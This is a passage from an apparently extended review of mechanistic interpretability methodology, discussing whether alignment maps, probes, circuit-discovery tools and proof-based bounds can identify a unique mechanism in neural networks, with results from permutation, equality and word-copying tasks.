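If its assumptions hold, the theorem implies that a perfect map also exists for the copy-the-first-object algorithm. In the experiments, accuracy for that algorithm stayed near 50 per cent, which is chance level, even with the non-linear map.

Sutter and colleagues found that, with the usual 1,280,000 training swaps, IIA did not exceed 0.55 even on the training set, so the map had not simply fitted its training swaps and failed on new ones. When they cut the training set to 1,000 swaps, IIA rose above 0.99. The map could therefore memorise a small table of the kind used in the proof, but it was too small to learn the full table.

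They also checked whether the network had discarded x1. It had not, strictly speaking, since no two inputs shared a hidden state. But it had moved some of them very close together. They measured the smallest distance between any two hidden states, separately for pairs of inputs that agree on both equalities and pairs that do not:

| | Agree on both equalities | Differ on at least one |
|---|---|---|
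| Input | 0.085 | 0.16 |
| Layer 1 | 0.00057 | 0.011 |
| Layer 2 | 0.00045 | 0.012 |
| Layer 3 | 0.00033 | 0.015 |

The second distance is about twice the first among the inputs, and about 45 times the first by the third layer. The trained network keeps apart inputs that differ in their equalities and squeezes the others together, so only tiny differences still encode the identity of x1. A map with unlimited power could still use those differences, but a real one has difficulty doing so. Sutter and colleagues also found that the copying algorithm aligned somewhat better during the first half of the network's training, particularly in the third layer, and that this effect then faded. The squeezing might also explain this.

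Their explanation is consistent with the theorem but limits its practical significance. With a map of fixed size and plenty of data, IIA did distinguish between algorithms, and the one it rejected is the least plausible account of the network. A defender of causal abstraction could reasonably say that vacuity is a danger only for maps more powerful than anyone uses. The reply is that a map of fixed size measures how easily a variable can be worked out from a layer. This is often related to what the network computes, but the random networks show that it need not be.

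### Whether the maps generalise

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting. Constructing it requires knowing every input and every response of the later layers in advance. A natural safeguard is to require that a map work on cases unlike those used to fit it.

In the main language experiments, no text appeared in both the training and the test set, but names did. Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on the 410-million-parameter model with one set of names for training and a different set for evaluation. They could no longer align the randomly initialised model, even with a complex map. For the fully trained model, the non-linear map still aligned perfectly and the linear map reasonably well. So the earlier success in aligning the untrained model depended on reusing names from the training set.

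This is the study's best evidence against the view that powerful maps are useless, but it has two limits. First, new test cases do not always expose a map that performs the computation itself. In the equality task, the objects were random vectors, so almost all the test swaps were new, yet an untrained network still passed 80 per cent of them. An equality check works the same way on any vectors, whereas the map for the language model seems to have relied on features of particular names. Second, the test with new names involved only one algorithm. It separated a trained model from an untrained one, but it did not show that a rival algorithm would fail on the trained model. The experiments that compared rivals, on networks with a known algorithm, used new swaps from the same distribution, and both algorithms passed.

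Results also varied when the researchers repeated the language experiment on five versions of the 410-million-parameter model trained from different random starts. One version never learned the task, and another learned it but aligned poorly under the non-linear map. They think they probably trained the map for that version poorly. If so, a low IIA is ambiguous too, since it can result from a badly trained map as well as a wrong algorithm.

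### The older dispute about probes

Interpretability researchers had already met this problem with probes, such as the one Allen-Zhu and Li used to recover hidden grammar symbols. A probe that is too simple may miss information the network uses, but one that is too powerful may itself compute the property it is meant to detect. If a hidden state stored only the four objects of the equality task, a good non-linear probe could still detect whether the first two match, even if the network never compared them.

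Sutter and colleagues list several attempts to settle how powerful a probe should be. Researchers controlled for a probe's ability to memorise, measured how its accuracy grew with its complexity, preferred probes with short descriptions, and tried probes that learn without labels. Sutter and colleagues think none of these resolved the dispute, because choosing a probe means assuming something about how networks encode information, and researchers had no agreed theory of how they do.

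Many researchers moved from probes to interventions partly to escape this difficulty. A probe shows only that information is present, whereas changing the hidden state and observing the output tests whether the network uses it. But the alignment map also has to be learned, and its complexity raises the same question as the probe's. The problem is worse in one respect, because a probe only reads hidden states, while an alignment map also determines which state goes back into the network after a swap. It can therefore add computation both when reading a state and when writing one back.

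Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice between linear and non-linear maps the "non-linear representation dilemma". The theorem does not apply to linear maps, but these may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly. As evidence that such encodings exist, they cite studies reporting that language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, and that recurrent networks store sequences non-linearly. Non-linear maps could find such variables, but no principle determines how complex a map can be before its success is no longer evidence about the network.

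As the Pythia model learned the task, the linear map improved while the powerful map scored equally well throughout, so the linear map seems to reflect something real in the model. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also point out that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task. They advise deciding case by case. Researchers may restrict the map to a linear one if they have good reason to expect a linear encoding, but otherwise they have to weigh accuracy against complexity.

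Most researchers still use linear maps. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama handles cyclic concepts, searches for each variable with a low-rank orthogonal matrix, which picks out a small linear subspace. The theorem implies that the conclusions of such studies depend on an assumption about encoding that IIA cannot test. It does not directly undermine the studies, although critics have reported false features under linear maps too.

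### Rocks, walls and automata

Philosophers of mind discussed a similar argument decades earlier. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam claimed to prove that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) reconstructs the proof using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so each minute has its own set of physical states. If "a" means that the rock is in a state from the first, third, fifth or seventh minute, and "b" means that it is in a state from the second, fourth or sixth, then the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches the automaton's sequence A, B, A, B, A, B,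 A.

Searle similarly argued in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) that, by the textbook definition of computation, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the program's formal structure. He thought a tighter definition could probably block this result. His deeper objection was that a physical state counts as computational only relative to someone who interprets it that way.

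Chalmers replied that Putnam had matched only a single run. For the rock to implement the automaton, it would have to move from state a to state b however it came to be in a, even if the surroundings had been slightly different. States that the automaton did not visit in that run would also need physical counterparts that behave correctly. Interpretability researchers use interventions for a similar reason.

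But Chalmers then showed that his two objections are easy to meet. His construction uses a system with a clock, which reliably steps through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. We can label each physical state by its clock reading and dial setting, and assign these pairs to the automaton's states one after another. Every transition of the automaton then has a physical counterpart that would occur reliably, so any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no inputs. As in Sutter and colleagues' proof, a label identifies each situation completely, and whoever writes the mapping uses the labels to supply the right answer. Chalmers concluded that a useful account of implementation needs automata with more internal structure, which place much stronger constraints on a physical system.

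Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended the weaker claim that over a finite time every open system implements the sequence of states an automaton goes through when it runs a program. Shagrir asked whether Chalmers's theory, or any other, can rule out one system implementing several automata at once. Méloux and colleagues later asked nearly the same question about neural networks.

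Putnam only relabels the rock's states, but an alignment map has to produce activations that, when put back into the network, make the later layers give the predicted answer. Fitting an arbitrary algorithm to a network is therefore harder than fitting an automaton to a rock, which makes the theorem more surprising than Putnam's claim.

Chalmers also considered the objection that Putnam's states are unnatural because they group physical states that have nothing in common. He did not pursue it, because he saw no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support the objection. Researchers who allow only linear alignment maps draw such a distinction for neural networks, and they need a reason other than high IIA to think that it matches how networks store their variables.

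## The case that suitable restrictions pick out a real mechanism

A realist about mechanisms can accept both the counts from small networks and the theorem on unrestricted maps. A trained network has definite weights, and each neuron affects later ones in a definite way, so the realist thinks there is a fact about how the network computes. If incompatible explanations pass the same tests, she concludes that the tests are too weak.

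Neuroscientists have faced the same problem. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region used in song disrupts singing immediately, but destroying the region causes only a temporary deficit. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, explain that sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so it does not isolate what the region does. They advise researchers to state which operation a component supposedly performs, then choose interventions for which rival accounts predict different results.

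This advice does not help against the theorem, because every rival explanation can pass every swap test if the maps are unrestricted. The realist also has to restrict what counts as an explanation.

### Implementation without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give the fullest philosophical defence of causal abstraction in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted alignment maps. A network implements an algorithm if some map in the class re-describes the network so that the algorithm abstracts it. The class might contain only rotations, or every invertible function.

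Besides the natural algorithm for hierarchical equality, they describe a second circuit that computes the left equality, D1, and the final answer, D2, which it works out in one step from all four objects and then copies to the output. The right equality appears nowhere in this circuit, but the right pair matches exactly when D1 and D2 agree. An invertible map can therefore replace D2 with whether D1 and D2 agree, which makes the second circuit look just like the natural algorithm.

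For the base (△, △, △, □) again, D1 is True and D2 is False, so the map gives a left equality of True and a right equality of False. Swapping in a left equality of False makes both equalities False. To convert back, the map must set D1 to False and D2 to True, and the circuit outputs True, as the natural algorithm predicts. But the output depends only on D2, so the swap worked because the map calculated the new answer and wrote it to D2.

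Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that the second circuit implements the natural algorithm. They are "inclined to accept" implementation under any class of maps, including the unrestricted class in the theorem. On their interventionist view, a causal explanation identifies what makes a difference to an outcome and how someone could control it, and the map does this perfectly. They even suggest reading the theorem's proof as a recipe, in principle, for controlling a network through any suitable algorithm.

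Geiger and colleagues deny, however, that every true claim of implementation explains much. People usually want to know what a network will do on untried inputs or after more training, not just to understand one fixed behaviour at one moment. Suppose a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces, and we think she computes two equalities and compares them. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect her to solve the task with arrows. Geiger and colleagues argue that an explanation supports such predictions when its variables correspond to states "native to how the system works".

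This gives realists less than they might want, because Geiger and colleagues think the appropriate restrictions may differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks, and they tie claims about implementation to the explainer's purposes. They also say that the maps in the theorem were strikingly hard to learn in practice. That was true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but Sutter and colleagues learned nearly perfect maps for the other two algorithms.

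### What each restriction rules out

A researcher who permits only linear maps can reject the re-description of the second circuit. Suppose D1 and D2 are stored as 0 or 1, and the output is True when D2 is above 1/2. After a swap under a linear map, D2 is the sum of one contribution from the source and one from the base. Take two sources, one with a matching left pair and one without, and two bases, one with a matching right pair and one without. The natural algorithm requires a sum above 1/2 when the source and base both have a match or both lack one, and a sum of at most 1/2 in the two mixed cases. The two high sums would then total more than 1 and the two low sums at most 1, but both totals add up the same four contributions, so at least one of the four swaps must fail.

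Linear maps miss any variable that the network stores non-linearly, though Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found such a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Linearity also does not guarantee a true explanation, since *Parasite Features* reports spurious pathways under linear maps.

Requiring a map to work on unseen inputs rules out maps that memorise, such as those that fitted an untrained language model only on familiar names. It can also make an explanation more useful. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found using linear maps helped predict whether a language model would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency.

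But somebody has to decide which new inputs belong to the same task, and a failure on them is ambiguous. If the child fails with arrows, she may never have compared two equalities, or she may be able to do so only for shapes and faces. A map that itself performs a general computation will also generalise, as the maps for the untrained equality network did.

A third restriction is to intervene on all the algorithm's variables jointly. The definition that Geiger and colleagues use already requires the network and the algorithm to agree whichever set of variables a researcher changes, but she might test only one variable at a time. A network could store two copies of each equality, compute its answer from the second copies, and then reverse the answer if either first copy disagrees with its second. A researcher who takes the first copies to be the algorithm's variables will find that changing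 one equality reverses the network's answer, as it would in the algorithm. If she changes both, the algorithm's answer stays the same but the network's answer is reversed, so the joint test reveals a mistake that the single tests miss.

The computation needed for joint tests grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten variables form 1,023 non-empty sets, and each set needs many choices of base and source. The theorem also still holds under joint tests, because its maps pass joint swaps too.

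Finally, a researcher can require an explanation to account for every component, either by giving it a role or by proving a limit on how much it could change the output. This rules out explanations that describe some neurons correctly but ignore what others contribute to the output. The requirement is very hard to meet for a large network, because many components are left without a role and their possible effects add up. The clearest test of this restriction comes from a dispute about networks with a single hidden layer.

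### Multiplying permutations

The networks in the dispute learn to multiply permutations of five items. A permutation is a way of rearranging the items, and multiplying two permutations means doing one rearrangement after the other. Five items have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs, each with one correct answer.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explains such a network with representation theory, which assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to multiplying the permutations. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them. It then multiplies the result by the inverse of each candidate answer's matrix and adds up the diagonal entries. For the right candidate, the product is the identity matrix, whose diagonal has the largest possible sum.

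There was considerable evidence for this explanation. Two of the possible families of matrices accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. Using only that part of the scores reduced the network's error by 70 per cent, and removing the rest made no difference. The tables in which the network stores its inputs could have had rank 120, but their rank was only 17, which is what these two families require (16 for a 4 × 4 matrix and 1 for a single number).

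Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. A coset here is a set of permutations that share some feature, such as moving item 5 to place 1. In one of their examples, a neuron detects whether the product has this feature. The right-hand permutation acts first and moves item 5 to some intermediate place. The left-hand permutation then takes the item in one particular place and moves it to place 1. Each permutation contributes a number according to the place involved:

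| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand permutation moves item 5 here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Left-hand permutation moves the item here to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The numbers sum to zero if and only if the two places are the same, which means item 5 ends up in place 1. If the sum is anything else, the network can rule out answers that put item 5 there. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so another neuron with the signs reversed has to cover those cases. With five items and five places, 25 such facts are enough to identify any permutation without matrix multiplication.

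Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five items and 100 on permutations of six, and more than 99.2 per cent of the neurons responded at least partly according to cosets. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for the single number that records whether a permutation is even or odd. They argued that most of the evidence for the representation account fitted the coset account equally well. They then changed the networks to test the coset account, and the results matched their predictions.

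### An intervention that could not fail

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this task has no subgroups from which to form useful cosets, so the coset account cannot be true of these networks. The accuracies were nevertheless similar:

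| Change to the network | Permutations of five items | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the tables for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The last change also reduced the error in both cases, although Stander and colleagues had cited this effect as one the representation account did not predict. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was weak evidence for it. At least in this dispute, this strongly supports the realist's diagnosis that the tests were too weak.

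Wu and colleagues then looked more closely at the weights. In the main family of matrices for permutations of five items, each permutation's matrix shuffles the same five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space. They call such a set of arrows a *ρ-set*, where ρ stands for the representation. They found neurons for every ordered pair of arrows, 25 pairs in all. When the network adds up these neurons' contributions, the score for a candidate answer depends only on how that candidate differs from the true product.

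This account incorporates much of the other two. A set of neuron weights has the ρ-set form exactly when it has both the representation pattern that Chughtai and colleagues noticed and the coset pattern that Stander and colleagues noticed. Both groups described individual neurons correctly, but neither fully explained how the neurons combine.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues compared explanations using a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which had tested it on small transformers that find the largest number in a list. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove a minimum accuracy for it without running it on every input.

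The proof starts with an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. The researcher calculates how far the right answer's score leads the best wrong one in this network, then how much the differences between the ideal and the real network could reduce that lead. If the lead is 5 and the differences could reduce it by at most 3, the real network must give the right answer on that input. The share of inputs that pass this test is a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the real network. Anything the explanation omits increases the possible reduction, so the test enforces the requirement to account for leftovers.

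The guarantee holds even if the explanation is false, because a false explanation can only make the bound worse. Running all the inputs would give the exact accuracy, so the proof is useful only if it is faster than that. A ρ-set explanation makes the proof fast because the idealised network has the same lead on every input, so one run is enough to find it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a general way to assess both the accuracy and the simplicity of a mechanistic explanation.

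Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five items. Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average, compared with 0.75 seconds for the ρ-set proof. That proof guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. The coset proof guaranteed nothing for any of them, because the possible differences from the real network were much larger than the correct answer's lead.

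### What the proofs decided

The proofs strongly support the ρ-set account for nearly half the networks. They also showed that many of the others work differently. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of arrows, and in others a quantity that should have been constant varied between neurons. Yet all 100 networks had both patterns the earlier groups had found, so researchers who checked only for those patterns would have thought they understood all of them.

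The case against the earlier accounts is less conclusive. Wu and colleagues say that a useless bound is not strong evidence against an explanation, because translating an informal account into a proof involves choices, and their choices may have been too pessimistic about cosets. They report no separate bound for the representation account. They criticize it for never explaining how ReLU neurons could multiply matrices, but this omission does not refute the account.

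A tight bound doesn't make an explanation unique either. Wu and colleagues also describe the ρ-set circuit as a plane that separates the identity matrix from the matrices of all other permutations. Both descriptions have the same equation and therefore the same idealised network, so the bound can't be used to choose between them.

The method is also hard to extend to larger networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies "compounding structureless errors" as a key obstacle. These are small discrepancies with no pattern that an explanation could capture, and a worst-case proof has to assume that they all push towards the wrong answer. The paper suggests that guarantees for typical cases might work better, but they would no longer rule out every bad case.

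### Where the restrictions get their support

Critics object that each restriction is itself an assumption about the network, and that experiments relying on this assumption cannot confirm it. Sutter and colleagues raised this difficulty for linear maps. Geiger and colleagues partly agree, saying that a restriction based on "natural" states, or on an independent theory of representation, would have to rest on more than interventions.

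Theoretical work on identifiability does not remove the difficulty. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) studies which changes to a network's coordinates would preserve an abstraction, but it takes the abstraction and the grouping of coordinates as given. It can show how much freedom remains after someone has chosen an explanation, but not whether that explanation is the right one.

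The best reply is that evidence not used in the original test can support a restriction. In the dispute about permutations, for example, Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn one family of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another family of the same size, which their account did not explain. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest ρ-set has 5 arrows for the first family and 10 for the second, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. The size of the smallest ρ-set also correctly ranks the remaining families by how often networks learn them. The frequencies were already known, so this was not a prediction, but neither the proofs nor the interventions had used them. Researchers can also test a restriction on networks into which they have built a known mechanism.

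Proofs need a somewhat different defence. The bound holds however the network stores information, but a short proof is a sign of the real mechanism only if networks compute in ways that make short proofs possible. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn solutions with short descriptions, which is a reason to expect compact mechanisms in general. However, Wu and colleagues found many networks that had learned the task but did not fit their compact account.

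So the realist can justify some restrictions, and these eliminate many rival explanations but not all of them. Alice's and Bob's explanations of the XOR network both use linear maps, pass joint swaps and account for every neuron. Each is an exact rewriting of the same inequality, so they agree on every new input and support equally tight bounds. If that network has only one mechanism, the realist has to say that Alice and Bob both described it, even though they disagree about which gate the output neuron is.

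## The case that different circuits are one mechanism, and the evidence against it

Some researchers think that when two searches of a network return different circuits, the circuits may be partial views of one computation, which is also what the realist has to say about Alice's and Bob's explanations. Small, incidental differences in the data or the search may determine which circuit a researcher finds. On this view, a discovery method samples from a class of interchangeable circuits. Experiments identify the class but not any particular member, just as observations of x and y identify the product ab but not a and b separately.

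Treating different circuits as one mechanism requires a standard for when they are interchangeable, and equal outputs are too weak. In the six-component toy network, v1 gives x2 directly, while v2 and v4 together recover it by combining x1 with x1 ⊕ x2. Both circuits are correct on every input, but they compute the answer in different steps.

### When two explanations are equivalent

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a stricter standard. They treat an interpretation as an algorithm described at a chosen level of detail, and count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. For approximate equivalence, they define the distance between two interpretations as the largest gap between any implementation of either one and the closest implementation of the other.

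By this standard, Alice's and Bob's explanations are not equivalent, even though one network implements both. An XOR network with two hidden neurons, one active only for (1, 0) and the other only for (0, 1), implements Alice's explanation, because these are her two groups and the output neuron can serve as her OR gate. But neither hidden neuron is active for (0, 0) or (1, 1), so the hidden layer is the same for both inputs. Bob's NAND is 1 for (0, 0) and 0 for (1, 1), so no alignment map could recover it from that layer. A single network that fits both explanations is therefore not enough evidence that they are equivalent.

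The definition also depends on which alignment maps the researcher permits. If she permits every map, Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that all algorithms for a task have the same implementations, at least among networks that meet the theorem's assumptions. The definition would then treat all these algorithms as equivalent, including the one that computes two equalities and the one that only copies the first object. Sun and Toneva's standard is therefore informative only if the researcher restricts the maps.

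### Comparing networks without naming their algorithms

Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a score called *congruity*. Given two networks and a circuit for each, the researcher makes two variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. She then checks whether a variant of the first network is closer to the other variant of that network or to a variant of the second. The distance depends on how well a linear transformation of each variant's hidden states reproduces the other's. She makes the same comparison starting from the second network, then repeats the procedure with new variants.

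If the networks use the same algorithm, the sibling should be closer about half the time. If they use different algorithms, it should nearly always be closer. With p as the share of comparisons in which the sibling is closer,

congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|

This gives 1 when p is 0.5, 0.5 when p is 0.75, and 0 when p is 1.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the score on networks whose algorithms were known. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand. Four sort the list and compare the result with the expected sequence, and the other two count and look for duplicates. They converted each algorithm into a transformer, then generated 100 variants with different architectures and weights but the same algorithm. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate.

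Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting group but only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. A score of 0.43 means the sibling was closer in almost four out of five comparisons, so by this measure the sorting algorithms are related but distinct. Accuracy could not have distinguished these networks, because they all do the task almost perfectly.

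Sun and Toneva then applied the score to indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. They could not explain some exceptions. For example, Pythia-160M was unusually close to GPT-2 medium.

This is good evidence that hidden states can show differences between algorithms that don't appear in their outputs. It does not settle whether two circuits in the same network are one mechanism, because the procedure makes the variants from an assumed circuit. If that circuit omits a backup route, altering the supposedly irrelevant components could change the mechanism. A low score is also ambiguous, since two networks could store the same variables in ways that are not related by any linear transformation.

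### Circuits for common and rare words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a direct test on circuits from the same network, using one task and varying only how common the words are. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five again. It should then give the target, whether the words are common or rare.

They divided words into four bands by their frequency in the Pythia models' training text, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They drew three separate datasets for each condition. With five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this gave 75 circuits.

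They found each circuit with ACDC, an algorithm that tests the connections between components, called *edges*, one at a time. ACDC replaces the value an edge carries with the value it would carry on a corrupted input, which here has random words in place of the five repeated ones. If this changes the model's output distribution by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the edge.

The table gives the average overlap between circuits, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It also gives the circuits' average accuracy on the condition they came from and on the other conditions.

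| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In the largest model, a circuit extracted for rare words and one extracted for common words share little more than a third of their edges. But two circuits for the same frequency band overlap hardly more than that, and each circuit works nearly as well on words of other frequencies. The low overlap therefore doesn't show that the model handles rare words by a different mechanism. The researchers call this pattern "phantom specialization".

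The circuits also had a common core, made up of the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. In every model above 70 million parameters, this core recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance. The edges that appeared in all five conditions did much worse, recovering only 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. So the shared mechanism, if there is one, includes more than the edges found in every circuit.

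Interchangeable edges would explain this. In the toy network, a circuit that needs x1 can get it from v2 or v3, so a greedy search discards the first one it tests and then has to keep the other. If a language model has many such pairs, slight changes in the data could decide which edge survives, and some circuits could be missing an edge that matters. A separate measure of importance supports this account. Most edges found in only one condition ranked too low on it to be included in a circuit of the same size, while most edges found in all five ranked well inside the cut-off.

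### Better circuits and specialised circuits

One large difference does not show in the averages. In the 1.4B model, circuits extracted from the two more common bands were only 72 per cent accurate on the two rarer bands, while circuits extracted from those rarer bands averaged about 83 per cent on their own band. On the rarer bands, then, the two sets of circuits are not interchangeable.

In the other direction, the rare-word circuits scored 92 per cent on common words, slightly above the 91 per cent that the common-word circuits averaged on their own bands. The rare-word circuits are larger (about 2,500 edges, compared with about 2,100) and do better on both kinds of word. The common-word circuits therefore seem to be less complete, rather than to implement a different mechanism. But this means that circuits are interchangeable only if they are of roughly equal quality.

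*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also measures transfer by starting with the edges found in all five conditions (the core) and adding those it describes as specific to one band. Adding these edges helped other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as it helped that band. In every model, however, the gain on the band itself equals the gap between the core and the full circuit. The measure therefore probably compares full circuits rather than isolating the edges found in only one condition, and it adds little to the accuracies in the table.

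The researchers also ran interchange interventions on the whole model, swapping the internal state at the last word between texts from different bands. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the source text at least 94 per cent of the time, and swaps within a band did no better than swaps between bands. This shows that the model represents common and rare words in compatible forms at the swapped layer. It is weaker evidence about how the model finds the target, because these results came from late layers, such as the 21st of 24 in the largest model, where the state may already contain the answer.

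### Components or connections

A circuit's score depends on which edges a researcher keeps when she tests it. In *edge-level* evaluation, she keeps only the edges in the circuit. In *source-level* evaluation, she keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit. If a component has 50 outgoing edges and the circuit contains one of them, source-level evaluation keeps all 50.

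*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports edge-level and source-level accuracy for the common core, the edges found in all five conditions. In the 1.4B model, accuracy was about 12 per cent at edge level and about 97 per cent at source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. In the 70M model, the gap was 22 points. The common core is incomplete in the larger models, and these figures are not for the circuits that ACDC returned. But they show that a very incomplete set of edges can score almost perfectly on a source-level test.

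Many earlier studies reported circuits as sets of components and evaluated them at source level. Two such circuits may get similar results because the test restores most of the same edges to both, whatever the discovery algorithm selected. Source-level evaluation therefore overstates the evidence that a particular circuit is sufficient, and possibly the evidence that two circuits are equivalent.

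### What the transfer tests could have missed

The transfer results are mostly negative, so their value depends on how small a difference the tests could have detected. The tests had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own condition only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. These figures are optimistic because the 15 comparisons for each model came from only three draws of data and were not independent.

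In the tests, circuits were 1.6 to 2.9 points more accurate on their own condition, a statistically significant advantage in all five models. The researchers attribute this advantage to their method of removing edges, because it disappeared when they set activations to zero instead. But zeroing broke the three largest models so badly that the added edges improved accuracy by less than half a point on any condition, too little for an advantage to show up.

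Another check replaced activations with averages. The advantage was not significant in any model, but in the three largest models the estimates were about two to four times as large as before. The common core barely worked under this method, so those estimates are very noisy. Together, the checks do not show that the original advantage was an artefact. The circuits may still specialise slightly by word frequency, but the effect would be small compared with the accuracy they share.

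A positive control gives some reassurance that the researchers' procedure can distinguish different mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first symbol determines which of two rules applies. Under one rule the network must copy an answer from earlier in the prompt, and under the other it must ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of these, removing the attention units damaged only the copying rule, while removing the units that process each position separately damaged only the memorised rule. The researchers then ran their usual procedure on those six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, compared with 0.21 for different rules, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other at all.

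So the procedure can detect separate mechanisms. But the two rules in this control give different answers to the same prompt, so a circuit for one rule would fail on the other. Two mechanisms that give the same answers are much harder to detect. If a network contained a sorting algorithm and a counting algorithm, either of which could do a task alone, circuits for both would transfer perfectly to new inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* acknowledges that its evidence supports the claims that extraction is unstable and that multiple circuits are valid, but does not establish whether the model has several independent pathways.

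One result counts against completely separate pathways for copying. Removing a circuit's edges while keeping the rest of the model reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44 per cent for the other six. An independent backup would probably have kept working, unless the corrupted values from the removed edges overwhelmed it. Partly overlapping pathways are still possible.

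The researchers repeated the main tests on a grammatical task, in which the model reads a phrase such as "The curtains near the scaffold" and chooses between "is" and "are". Circuits again transferred well, and edges shared by most conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Rare words did not tend to yield larger circuits here, so that pattern seems specific to the copying task.

### When the settings change

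*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reaches a much less favourable conclusion. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of those systems. Mahale asks whether two competent analysts would file compatible statements if they used the same tool on the same model with different but reasonable settings.

The model was GPT-2 small and the task was indirect object identification. Each setting specified how to score edges, what to replace removed activations with, how to evaluate the circuit, how strict to be about its size, which prompts to use and which random seed. Mahale took every option from a published implementation and fixed the analysis plan in advance. One of the seven scoring methods did not run, which left 15,840 settings. Of these, 7,561 yielded a circuit that met the selection rule.

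A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about whether early, middle or late layers dominated and how widely the circuit was spread. Two randomly chosen settings gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement, from 41 per cent of the settings, described a widely distributed circuit in early layers. The second most common, from 28 per cent, described a sparse circuit in late layers. Using a single evaluation metric throughout reduced disagreement only to 59.4 per cent.

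The circuits themselves had little in common. The median overlap between two circuits was 4 per cent. Mahale also compared which examples each circuit got right, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond what two circuits with the same accuracies would reach if their errors were unrelated. Raw agreement was 60 per cent, but kappa was only 0.015. Mahale concludes from this that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable, and so rejects the suggestion that they are one mechanism described in different words.

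Among circuits with the same number of edges, the statements differed on 27.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 42.3 per cent for random sets of edges of matching size, so the circuits were not simply noise. Mahale's study is a preprint on one model and one task. A replication on Pythia-160M was planned but had not begun when the preprint appeared in August 2026.

### Why the two studies disagree

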